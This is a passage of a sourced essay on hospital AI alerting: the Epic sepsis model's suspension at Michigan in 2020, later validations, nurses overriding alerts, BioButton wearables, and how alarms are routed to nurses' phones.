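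Hospitals had to discover this themselves. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that the tool did not need Food and Drug Administration review before hospitals used it, and that nobody had to report to a central body when faulty AI affected a patient's care.

### April 2020

Michigan had switched off the alerts more than a year before the evaluation appeared, for a different reason. In spring 2020 its nurses reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", in Singh's words to Piatek. The hospital paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient.

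Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The hospital's clinical AI governance committee took the model out of use. Singh chaired the committee and co-wrote the letter. The letter attributes the problem to *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was a reasonable hint of bacterial sepsis. In April 2020 it often meant Covid-19, but the model's weights had not changed.

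*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts the scores would produce at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, including Michigan's. The researchers aligned the dates so that week 0 was the week of each hospital's first Covid-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
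|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before and the third week after, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and patients who come in for those tend to be healthier. But even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from only 14% of the remaining patients, and the actual figure was 21%. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker, or whom the model scored as more likely to have sepsis.

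The count supports what the nurses said about the number of alerts, but it doesn't show that the extra alerts were wrong, because the researchers did not measure accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerting "spurious" but give no accuracy figures either. The positive predictive value may even have gone up, since it rises with the share of patients who have the condition, and severe Covid-19 can damage organs in much the same way as sepsis. An alert might then have been correct by the definition of sepsis but still unhelpful. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had built their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection.

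I'd be reluctant to call the suspension a proven success, then, though it was a reasonable decision. 

Nobody has published what happened to patients while the alerts were off. The earlier evaluation allows a rough estimate of how many could have been affected. An alert might have brought treatment forward for 183 patients in about 45 weeks, or four a week, while roughly 150 patients a week triggered one. These figures predate the pandemic and assume live alerts throughout the hospital. Some sepsis alerts do seem useful. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various systems and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts than without, but this is an association and is little evidence about a model as weak as Michigan's.

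Neither the letter nor the study that counted the alerts mentions a replacement, so the nurses and doctors presumably fell back on their own observations. Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decided to "decommission" the model, but the alerts later resumed. A validation study published in 2026 states that Michigan was using the first version for live alerts until it installed the second in November 2024. These accounts don't report when the hospital turned the alerts back on, who approved it or what they checked beforehand.

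### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Hospitals can also train it on their own past patients, which addresses one weakness of the fixed weights.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had each trained it locally. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

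| Health system | Score needed to flag 60% | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 94% | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 20% | 20.0% |

The new model is clearly better, but a nurse in Michigan might not notice. About one alert in eight is correct at this threshold, much as in the 2018–19 evaluation. The improvement is in the patients she would otherwise not have heard about, since the model now flags 60% of cases instead of 33%. (The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is approximate.)

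The last column also matters because Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Out of 100 patients with sepsis, the model would therefore flag 42, which is 60% of the 70 who remain after the exclusion.

One hospital can't simply use another's threshold. A score of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, but it would miss many more at Michigan, which needs a score of 14 to catch the same share. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another 2026 evaluation of the second version, covered 31,951 hospitalizations. It found a sensitivity of 62% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each correct one, which is close to the Michigan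 result.

Wong and colleagues did not test whether the second version saves lives. They would have preferred to run both versions silently before using either, but this was not feasible because the hospitals "were dependent on these models for clinical care", although one of them had earlier managed without its sepsis alerts during a pandemic. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still had the first.

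### TREWS and the recorded disagreement

Johns Hopkins uses a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). When it flags a patient, a clinician evaluates the alert and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. Over two years at five hospitals, physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) evaluated 89% of the alerts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Early warnings, few false alerts* puts the rate for older tools at about 10%.

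A dismissal counts as a response, so a high response rate does not show that the system is accurate. But it means the hospital has a record of how often its clinicians disagree with the system, and about which patients. In 2020, the committee at Michigan had to rely on complaints from nurses instead.

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams et al., 2022) examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

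The study can't show that the quick confirmations caused the difference, because nobody assigned them at random. A doctor is likely to confirm quickly when the signs of sepsis are plain and the ward is calm. Patients with plain signs may be easier to treat, and patients on calm wards may get better care with or without an alert. The bias could also run the other way, since plain signs can mean a more severe illness. Statistical adjustment can account only for what is in the record. Because all of these patients had alerts, the study compares fast and slow responses to TREWS and doesn't directly test whether patients do better in hospitals that have the system. A trial that turned the alerts on in only some randomly chosen wards would come much closer to showing whether they help.

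Suchi Saria, who led the research, has a financial interest in TREWS because she founded and runs Bayesian Health, which sells it. She also co-wrote the letter about Michigan's suspension of a competing product.

### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

The Michigan nurses noticed a problem because they were getting too many alerts. Too few would have been much harder to notice. Wright and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two of which stopped alerts from appearing. A reminder to check the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, stopped working after someone changed the drug's internal code in another system, because the reminder's rule still used the old code. A reminder to test children for lead stopped after someone accidentally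 edited its rule. The other two failures produced wrong alerts, in one case because of a software upgrade.

These were reminders about drugs and screening rather than warnings that a patient was deteriorating, but a sepsis model depends on the same kind of codes and connections. Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year. Officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be lower.

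Patients lose the same warnings whether a hospital suspends a model on purpose or the model's alerts fail silently. The silent failure is more dangerous because staff assume the software is still monitoring patients, whereas a hospital that suspends a model can tell staff to watch patients more closely.

A model can also lose accuracy while it keeps running. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, cite a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that abruptly became less accurate when the hospital changed its data software, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Accuracy can decline slowly too. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019.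 For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and gave seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period, a change too small for any nurse to detect from their own shifts.

### What a hospital needs before it suspends a model

Somebody has to have the authority to switch off a model. Michigan's committee already existed when the nurses complained, and it acted within weeks. But a committee can't easily meet in the middle of the night, so a hospital also needs a named person who can suspend the alerts immediately and answer for the decision later. That person depends on reports from the wards. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends making concerns easy to report and following up with the people who report them.

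Complaints will not reveal missing alerts, so the hospital has to count alerts, and its choice of measure matters. One week after the first Covid-19 cases, the daily total was 911, well within its usual range, but the share of patients with an alert had already reached 11%, higher than at any time in the preceding eight weeks. A hospital tracking only the total would have seen nothing unusual for another week.

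Counting alerts is a quick way to notice that an alert has stopped working only if the alert is common. A hospital that normally gets 20 sepsis alerts a day should investigate after a single day without any. If an alert normally appears at random about once a week, there is about a 5% chance that three weeks will pass without one. It is quicker to check a rare alert by entering an invented patient in a test copy of the system and seeing whether the alert appears.

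While the model is off, staff also need another way to screen for sepsis, and it should not have the fault that led to the suspension. Before prediction models, many hospitals used simple rules based on signs such as fever and fast breathing, but in April 2020 Covid-19 would have set off those rules too. Scheduled checks by nurses take more time, but nurses can allow for the pandemic. Whatever the hospital chooses, everyone on the wards has to know that the alerts are off, including staff who start the following week.

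A hospital needs to test the model before turning the alerts back on. It can keep calculating the scores without showing them to anyone, and compare them with what happens to the patients. How long this takes depends on how many sepsis cases the hospital sees. Measuring a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 cases. Michigan, with 1,345 cases in four months, could collect them in about five weeks. A small hospital with ten cases a month would need three years, so in practice it would have to pool its results with similar hospitals or accept a much less precise estimate.

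## Nurses who disagreed with an alert

The Michigan nurses who complained about their sepsis alerts could take their complaints to a committee that had time to consider the problem. A nurse who disagrees with one alert about one patient may have only minutes, and the person she has to persuade may be her superior.

### A dialysis patient in Nevada

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give a patient fluids after a sepsis alert, has worked at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson for 14 years. He told Scientific American that he was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he was listening to the crew's report, the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. Following hospital protocol, the charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told him to get her into a room immediately, take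 her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing. He warned that her body couldn't get rid of that much fluid and that it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

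An earlier Associated Press report, carried by Euronews as *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), says instead that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened, and doesn't mention dopamine. Both accounts could be true, since hospitals give dopamine as a drip, but it isn't clear how much fluid she received. Neither report includes the charge nurse's or the physician's side, or says whether the woman had sepsis. The hospital told Scientific American that it couldn't comment on a specific case but sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams".

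Hart had the power to refuse the treatment, but the woman's blood pressure was still dangerously low, and a physician had to order something else. The physician got involved only because they happened to be close enough to hear the argument. Otherwise Hart would have been left with a patient in danger and no treatment for her that he thought safe. A nurse in his position needs to know whom to call, and that person has to come quickly.

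The protocol put more pressure on Hart than the software did. The sepsis flag estimated whether the patient had sepsis, and it may well have been right, but it did not assess how much fluid the patient's kidneys could handle. The hospital had decided in advance that a flag should lead to fluids, and the charge nurse held to that decision after Hart gave a reason to depart from it. An exception for dialysis patients in the protocol might have prevented the argument, which could have happened even with a more accurate model.

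HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, has a different rule for its own sepsis alerts. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the alert prompts staff to assess the patient and to begin treatment if they confirm sepsis. The company reports that staff screen patients within 12 minutes of the alert on average. One estimate is that each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, in which case 12 minutes would raise it by less than 1%. That increase seems small enough to accept for the chance to notice a dialysis catheter, though some patients could wait much longer than the average.

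### A rule that the hospital says is only a recommendation

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, obeyed an alert she thought was wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the software flagged one of her patients for sepsis. Beebe was sure it had not accounted for his leukemia. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his bill. The test came back negative for sepsis.

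UC Davis described the rule differently, saying the blood test was recommended but not required. It said nurses didn't face discipline for overriding an algorithm "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care", and that a nurse who felt strongly that a protocol didn't suit her patient should use her judgment and contact the physician.

In both accounts, the nurse should call a physician. The accounts differ on whether she needs the physician's approval and what happens to her if she is wrong. If Beebe misunderstood the rule, then an experienced nurse who also represented the union there didn't know that she was free to override. The hospital would still have had a problem, because a nurse's decision on a night shift depends on what she believes will happen to her.

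The negative test doesn't prove that Beebe should have skipped it. Most patients with a sepsis alert don't have sepsis, so most tests would come back negative even under a sensible policy. Leukemia and its treatment weaken the immune system, which makes a missed infection especially dangerous. A blood test is also much less of a burden than a large dose of fluid is for a patient with failing kidneys, so a hospital could reasonably make the test harder to refuse.

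### The BioButton at UC Davis

In 2023, UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton on its bone marrow transplant unit. This coin-sized sensor sticks to the patient's chest. *A Retrospective Observational Study of Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (Weller, Mault and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Once a minute, it measures skin temperature and, if the patient is at rest, heart rate and breathing rate. It also tracks how active the patient is. The software issues a notification if the typical heart or breathing rate over an hour is too high or too low, if several readings are high together, or if either rate has climbed by at least 30% in two or four hours. The device does not measure blood pressure or blood oxygen.

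Beebe told Scientific American that the notifications flagged a change in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing. The kind of data the sensor collects may be part of the problem. Pain, fever, fear and bleeding can all raise the heart rate, so even if a notification gave an exact number, the nurse would still have to work out the cause.

The union's contract had let Beebe request a formal discussion with the hospital's leaders before the rollout. Nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to an alert. According to Beebe, the leaders had few clear answers. Without a stated response time, a nurse who finishes giving another patient's medication before responding can't tell whether she is setting sensible priorities or breaking a rule.

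The leaders did say that the sensor could help detect hemorrhagic strokes (bleeding in the brain), a particular risk for patients on the unit. Beebe objected that heart rate, breathing and temperature change late in such a stroke. Earlier signs include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking up, which the BioButton does not measure.

UC Davis stopped using the device after about a year. Beebe says this was because nurses were noticing the really sick patients much faster than the sensor did. The hospital said it had tested the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and found that the alerts offered no clear advantage over them. Both explanations can be true, but the hospital's applies only to units that already have other monitors. The sensor might add more on a ward where nobody takes a patient's pulse for four hours at a time.

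Weller and colleagues studied wards of that kind at two community hospitals, one in Texas and one in Oklahoma, where staff used the device to monitor patients during 11,977 hospital stays. Mault is the chief executive of BioIntelliSense, which makes the device. The researchers counted a patient as deteriorating if staff called the rapid response team or moved the patient to intensive care, or if the patient died. They excluded events such as planned transfers.

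| | Texas | Oklahoma |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications per patient per day | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Deteriorations | 124 | 71 |
| Deteriorations with a notification in the 24 hours before | 90 (73%) | 47 (66%) |
| Patient-days without a deterioration | 16,318 | 16,354 |
| Share of those days with a notification | 34% | 28% |

The notifications had predictive value, since they were more than twice as common before a deterioration as on an ordinary day. But ordinary days vastly outnumbered the others. In Texas, about 5,500 days (34% of 16,318) had a notification and no deterioration, while 90 deteriorations followed a notification. Roughly one in 60 days with a notification therefore came before a deterioration. In Oklahoma it was about one in 100, so a nurse at either hospital would have been right to say that the alerts were usually not followed by a deterioration.

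Some of the other notifications were useful. In Texas, staff recorded 114 stays in which a notification led to a new diagnosis or a new or changed order from a physician. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of those problems nurses would have found without the notifications.

### The same sensor in Houston

Houston Methodist Hospital uses the BioButton for every patient outside intensive care and sends the alerts to a different group of staff. KFF Health News' *Forget Ringing the Button for the Nurse* describes a control room, staffed around the clock, where about 15 nurses and technicians were watching hundreds of patients on large screens. One technician, Nutanben Gandhi, was watching 446. When an alert appears, she checks the patient's record for an easy explanation. If she finds one, she can dismiss the alert. Otherwise she contacts the nurses on the patient's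 floor. Control room staff can also make a video call to the patient's room.

At the rates in the table, 446 patients would produce between 12 and 18 notifications an hour, or one every three to five minutes. This is a rough estimate, because Houston's patients and settings may differ. Such a rate may explain why a hospital would want somebody to screen the alerts before they reach a nurse who is also giving medication and helping patients to the bathroom.

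Screening also moves the first decision to override away from the bedside. A nurse on the ward may never learn that a colleague elsewhere dismissed an alert about her patient. That colleague has the patient's record and past readings but can't feel the patient's skin. At the hospitals in Texas and Oklahoma, a single nurse screened alerts for 119 beds at one and up to 250 at the other. Screening ran only from eight to five on weekdays, so nobody was at the central station for nearly three-quarters of the week.

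Houston Methodist has also let the sensor replace some of the nurses' checks. Sarah Pletcher, a vice president of the hospital system, told KFF Health News that nurses could take routine vital signs every eight hours instead of every four. This adds risk because, in the study by Weller and colleagues, most of the deteriorations without a notification were transfers to intensive care for low blood oxygen or low blood pressure, which the BioButton doesn't measure. A patient with no other monitor could go twice as long without anyone checking either.

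The hospital says that patients are doing better because staff notice problems earlier, but KFF Health News gives no patient outcomes to support this. The hospital also says it has no plans to cut nursing staff. A nurse manager said that some nurses were nervous at first about checking vital signs less often, but that staff now love the device. Nurses in Houston had fewer rounds to make and colleagues to sort the alerts, while UC Davis nurses got new alerts on top of those from their existing monitors. This probably helps explain why the same sensor was better received in Houston.

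### Alerts from wearables in 48 studies

Beebe's complaint is common in research on wearables. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies from 19 countries. Of the 48 that looked at alerting, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Several studies linked frequent false alerts to alarm fatigue, and some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was deteriorating. Some hospitals or researchers disabled alarms or avoided using them because earlier experience had shown that nurses couldn't cope with the fatigue.

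The same review reported much more favorable results for early detection of deterioration. Of 39 studies, 33 reported a benefit and none reported a mainly negative effect. The sensors can detect real changes hours before ward staff do, but they can also produce so many alerts that staff stop paying attention to them.

Hospitals with better results had usually changed how alerts were triggered. They adjusted thresholds, averaged readings over a period, or delayed the alert until a reading had stayed abnormal for some time. In some cases this removed more than 90% of the alerts, and nurses found the systems easier to use. Some of the removed alerts may have been correct.

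Shaw and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, many of which were small pilots at a single hospital, and they counted each one equally whatever its size. Their 30 negative studies therefore don't show that alerts do more harm than good in 30 out of 48 hospitals. Some of the classifications are also debatable. They classed the BioButton study in Texas and Oklahoma as positive on alerting, but another reviewer could easily have classed it as mixed, because about three in ten ordinary patient-days there had a notification.

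### Surveys on permission to override

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, has run two surveys relevant to overrides. *Nurses vs. AI* reports the earlier one, and the union published the other in 2024. Black Book Research, a market research company, polled nurses in August 2026, and TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports the results.

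| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union, earlier survey | 1,042 registered nurses | AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were not in patients' best interests | 24% |
| | Only that 24%, about 250 nurses | They were allowed to override it | 17% |
| | | They needed a physician's or supervisor's permission | 34% |
| | | They were not allowed to override it | 31% |
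| Union, 2024 | Nurses whose hospitals use devices that capture images and sound | They couldn't change assessments from the software, such as pain scores | 29% |
| | Nurses whose hospitals use predictive scores | They couldn't modify the scores | 40% |
| Black Book, August 2026 | 202 nurses | They felt safe overriding AI | 38% |
| | | They used workarounds to reduce alerts | 49% |

In the earlier union survey, the 31% who weren't allowed to override were part of a small group, and amount to about 78 nurses, or 7% of everyone who answered. The question also covered staffing, where an override is quite different from declining to draw blood.

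The 2024 survey drew more than 2,300 responses from nurses and union members. Its figures are about whether nurses can change what the software displays, which is different from whether they can override it. A nurse may be unable to edit a risk score of 80 and still be free to decide that the patient needs nothing. A hospital may have a good reason to lock the score, because it can't evaluate a model later if staff have replaced its predictions with their own. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the union's magazine, blurs this distinction by reporting the 29% as nurses who "could not override the system".

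The union surveyed its own members in 2024, and its announcement doesn't give a response rate or describe how they were invited. Nurses who were angry about AI may have been more likely to answer. In the same announcement, the union called for an immediate pause on new AI in healthcare. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful labor voices against AI in its members' workplaces, though the union accepts that AI could help nurses. The survey is good evidence that some nurses face these restrictions, but a poor basis for estimating how many American nurses do.

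Black Book has no union membership to represent, but it polled only 202 nurses. Even if it had picked them at random, chance alone could have moved the 38% about seven points either way. TechTarget does not report how the company found the nurses, and they may not be typical. In the Black Book poll, 77% used AI within patient records and decision support. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* describes another 2026 survey, in which only 25% of nurses had personally used AI tools at work in the past 30 days. Some of that gap may come from the questions, since a nurse who receives a sepsis alert might not think of that as using AI.

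A hospital can allow overrides and still make nurses afraid to use them. In the Black Book poll, 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 51% said managers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. Nurses' unions have demanded protection from discipline for staff who disregard automated advice, and two California bills address legal protection.

The 49% figure for workarounds is hard to interpret, because a workaround could be anything from adjusting an unsuitable alarm limit to pulling off a sensor. I find it more worrying that 33% of the nurses in the poll were less willing to report a near miss, which is a mistake or fault that could have harmed a patient but didn't. If nurses work around bad alerts and stop reporting problems, a hospital may not know that anything is wrong.

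Wells and Park (2026) write in *AI Comes for Nursing*, an AI Now Institute report, that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for errors. They held focus groups with nurses, but for this claim they cite the union's 2024 survey announcement and the Scientific American article, so their report adds little independent evidence for it.

### The case for checking every alert

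In the stories of Hart and Beebe, the nurse was right, or at least had a strong argument. Press stories will tend to be like this, because a nurse who wrongly dismissed an alert has little reason to contact a reporter. Nurses also miss signs that sensors detect. Weller and colleagues describe a patient whose breathing rate was recorded as 22 breaths a minute at a bedside check, while the sensor recorded between 25 and 35. The notifications led staff to test the patient for Covid-19 and influenza. In another case, the sensor detected a heart rate above 120 about five hours before anyone on the ward recorded a fast heartbeat, and doctors diagnosed an irregular rhythm. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate what the device can do, so they show that such misses happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

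Some nurses may also be too willing to obey alerts. Jeff Breslin, who has trained nurses for years at a hospital in Michigan, told the *Wall Street Journal* that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. A nurse at another hospital in the same group as Hart's told *The Sacramento Bee* (2025) that when a pop-up flags a late task, someone who isn't confident in her skills "might just do it because the computer tells you". Permission to override won't help a nurse who never thinks of disagreeing, but requiring her to examine the patient first at least gives her findings of her own to compare with the alert.

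Kaiser Permanente has such a rule, according to one of its nurses. The company's 21 hospitals in Northern California use software called Advance Alert Monitor, which is meant to warn staff 12 hours before a ward patient deteriorates. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* explains that Kaiser removed the software's scores from bedside staff's screens and put a remote nurse between the software and each hospital's rapid response team. The remote nurse reviews the patient's chart and, according to Kaiser Permanente, decides whether anyone needs to act on site. If so, a rapid response nurse assesses the patient and, according to AHRQ, agrees the next steps with the bedside team.

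Elven Mitchell, an intensive care and rapid response nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from the central monitoring team. He estimated that about half the alerts are false. Following up a false alert can take him close to an hour, he said, because he has to call the attending physician and they both have to write a report. He would rather spend that time with patients he knows are very sick, whom he finds by asking other nurses whether any patients worry them. Kaiser told the magazine that its tools support clinicians, that the care team makes the decisions, and that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

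Mitchell's own estimate makes a fairly good case for the policy. If half of the alerts are correct, they are far more reliable than those of the sepsis model at Michigan, of which about one in eight were correct. Kaiser's nurses handle more than 16,000 alerts a year, or about two per hospital per day. If one of those two is false and takes an hour to check, each hospital loses about an hour of a nurse's time a day, plus some of a physician's. An hour is a lot to lose on a bad night, but a nurse who skipped the check whenever she felt sure would sometimes skip a patient who needed it. Mitchell also says that the system misses many of the sickest patients. Checking every alert doesn't help patients who never trigger one, and may take nurses away from them.

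Kaiser's rule also differs from the Nevada protocol Hart described, because it requires staff to look at the patient, while the protocol required them to start a treatment. Under Kaiser's rule, a nurse who examines the patient and finds nothing wrong can still override the alert and do nothing. The two reports after a false alert are harder to defend, given Limongi's warning that written justifications discourage nurses from disagreeing.

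Kaiser Permanente (2020) linked the program to lower mortality. Researchers compared patients who reached the alert threshold in hospitals that had the system with patients who reached it in hospitals still waiting for the system. This is better evidence than a nurse's impression or a company's assurance, but it shows only the combined effect of the software, the remote nurses and the response team. Nobody has tested whether patients would do worse if bedside nurses could decline some of the checks.

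Other researchers have used nurses' judgment to make the prediction itself. The CONCERN system analyzes how often and in what way nurses check on a patient, since they tend to visit and write more notes when someone "seems off". CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* reports that in a large randomized study, CONCERN predicted deterioration up to 42 hours earlier and was associated with better survival. The result supports Mitchell's habit of asking his colleagues whom they are worried about. But hospitals have reason to be careful with such a system, because if nurses come to rely on the score and make fewer visits to patients who worry them, the software loses the information it depends on.

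## Alerts sent through nurse-call systems, phones and ward screens

An alert often sounds beside one patient while the nurse is busy with another. A nurse on an American acute ward looks after about five to seven patients at a time, and more than 20 kinds of device there can produce alarms (McFarlane, Doig and colleagues, 2018, *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*). Many hospitals therefore send alerts to phones, pagers and ward screens, often through the nurse-call system that also carries patients' own calls for help.

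### From the bed to the nurse's phone

Suppose an unsteady patient starts to sit up at night. A camera or bed sensor detects the movement, and its software sends an alert to the alarm middleware, which collects alerts from many devices and routes them to staff. The middleware looks up the nurse assigned to that bed, and the nurse-call system rings her phone. She can accept the alert, decline it or fail to answer.

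Samantha Jacques, who directs clinical engineering at a Pennsylvania hospital, explains the choices involved in designing these systems in *Factors that Affect Design of Secondary Alarm Notification Systems* (2017), an article in a magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). Hospitals disagree about what should happen when the first nurse doesn't accept an alert. Some have the middleware escalate it to a colleague. Others don't escalate alerts and expect staff to hand them over before taking a break or leaving the ward. If the nurse is busy and the alert isn't escalated, it may reach nobody else. But escalation may send every unanswered alert on the ward to one charge nurse, and Jacques asks how that nurse would choose between several at once.

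In one of Jacques's examples, a patient rolls over and pulls off his heart-monitor leads. The middleware waits 30 seconds and alerts a care assistant, who doesn't deal with it. It alerts the nurse a minute later, 90 seconds after the leads came off, even though every part of the system worked as the hospital intended.

### Where the seconds go

The table shows a hypothetical fall-risk alert. The patient stands up 45 seconds after the sensor detects movement. If the nurse doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the alert escalates to the charge nurse, who is slightly farther from the room.

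| Seconds after the sensor detects movement | Nurse accepts | Nurse declines | Nurse can't answer | Nurse can't answer, and the middleware first waits 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's phone rings | 4 | 4 | 4 | 34 |
| Nurse responds, or her time runs out | 10 | 10 | 34 | 64 |
| Charge nurse's phone rings | – | 12 | 36 | 66 |
| Charge nurse accepts | – | 18 | 42 | 72 |
| Someone reaches the room | 30 | 48 | 72 | 102 |
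| Compared with the patient standing up | 15 seconds before | 3 seconds after | 27 seconds after | 57 seconds after |

When the nurse can't answer, the equipment accounts for only six of the 72 seconds. Waiting for her to respond takes 30 seconds, and the charge nurse's walk takes another 30. The nurse can save her patient 24 seconds by declining the alarm, but she may be unable to touch her phone. Jacques mentions staff who are in the middle of a sterile procedure or wearing protective equipment, and says most phone systems require several actions to accept an alarm.

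If the hospital cut the nurse's time to answer to 10 seconds, the charge nurse would reach the room at 52 seconds, but she would also receive many alerts that the nurse was about to accept.

The 30-second wait in the last column is a filter that Jacques recommends for alarms that often correct themselves, such as low oxygen readings caused by a patient moving, but advises against for life-threatening heart rhythms. It suits fall-risk alerts poorly because they are most useful before the patient stands. With the filter, even a nurse who accepted the alert immediately would arrive at 60 seconds.

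The IEC alarm standard requires manufacturers to state how long an alarm takes to leave the device and how long the receiving equipment may then take to signal it. Neither figure includes the time a nurse takes to respond, so a hospital that wants to know how long its patients wait has to measure the full time from alarm to response itself.

### What the alarm standard lets staff rely on

The standard distinguishes three kinds of system for sending alarms to other places.

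| Type of system | What it does | What happens if the link fails | What staff can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed information system | Passes on information about an alarm without guaranteeing delivery | Possibly nothing, but a remote device that can't report the failure must carry a warning | Nothing: they need another way to notice the alarm |
| Distributed alarm system | Confirms or guarantees delivery from each part of the system to the next | A technical alarm | The alarm reaching the device, or a sign that it could not |
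| Distributed alarm system with operator confirmation | Also lets the recipient accept or reject responsibility | A technical alarm | The same, plus a record of whether someone accepted |

An information system is for staff who already know about the alarm from another source. A nurse who can hear a bedside monitor might use her phone to see which limit the patient has crossed. If the hospital turns down the bedside monitor because "the phones get the alarms", it is relying on the phones to alert staff, which the system was not designed to do.

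A distributed alarm system can confirm that an alarm reached a nurse's phone, but she may not have the phone with her. Operator confirmation helps by letting her accept or reject responsibility for the alarm. If she does neither within a set time, the system enters a state called "responsibility undefined", which means that nobody is responding. The standard separates this state from a failed connection because a colleague can cover for a busy nurse, but a broken network needs a technician.

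Someone who accepts an alarm must also be able to withdraw that acceptance while the alarm is active. A nurse may need to do this if another patient collapses while she is on her way to the first. Like any acknowledgement, acceptance doesn't show that she has reached the patient.

ECRI, an American nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, says in *Evaluation Background* (2016) that the Food and Drug Administration clears alarm relay systems as medical devices, mainly as a secondary route for alarms. In *Using Third-Party Software for Alarm Notification* (2017), ECRI warns that a hospital's relay may combine software and hardware from several companies, some of which may not be regulated. Hospitals also use products in ways their clearance doesn't cover, either to save money or because they don't know the intended use. ECRI advises against this because it can delay alarms or stop them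 from arriving.

A nurse can't tell from her phone whether an alert's delivery is guaranteed, since messages with and without that guarantee may look the same. The hospital has to tell her whether a silent phone means that no alarms have occurred.

### Patients, colleagues and machines on one phone

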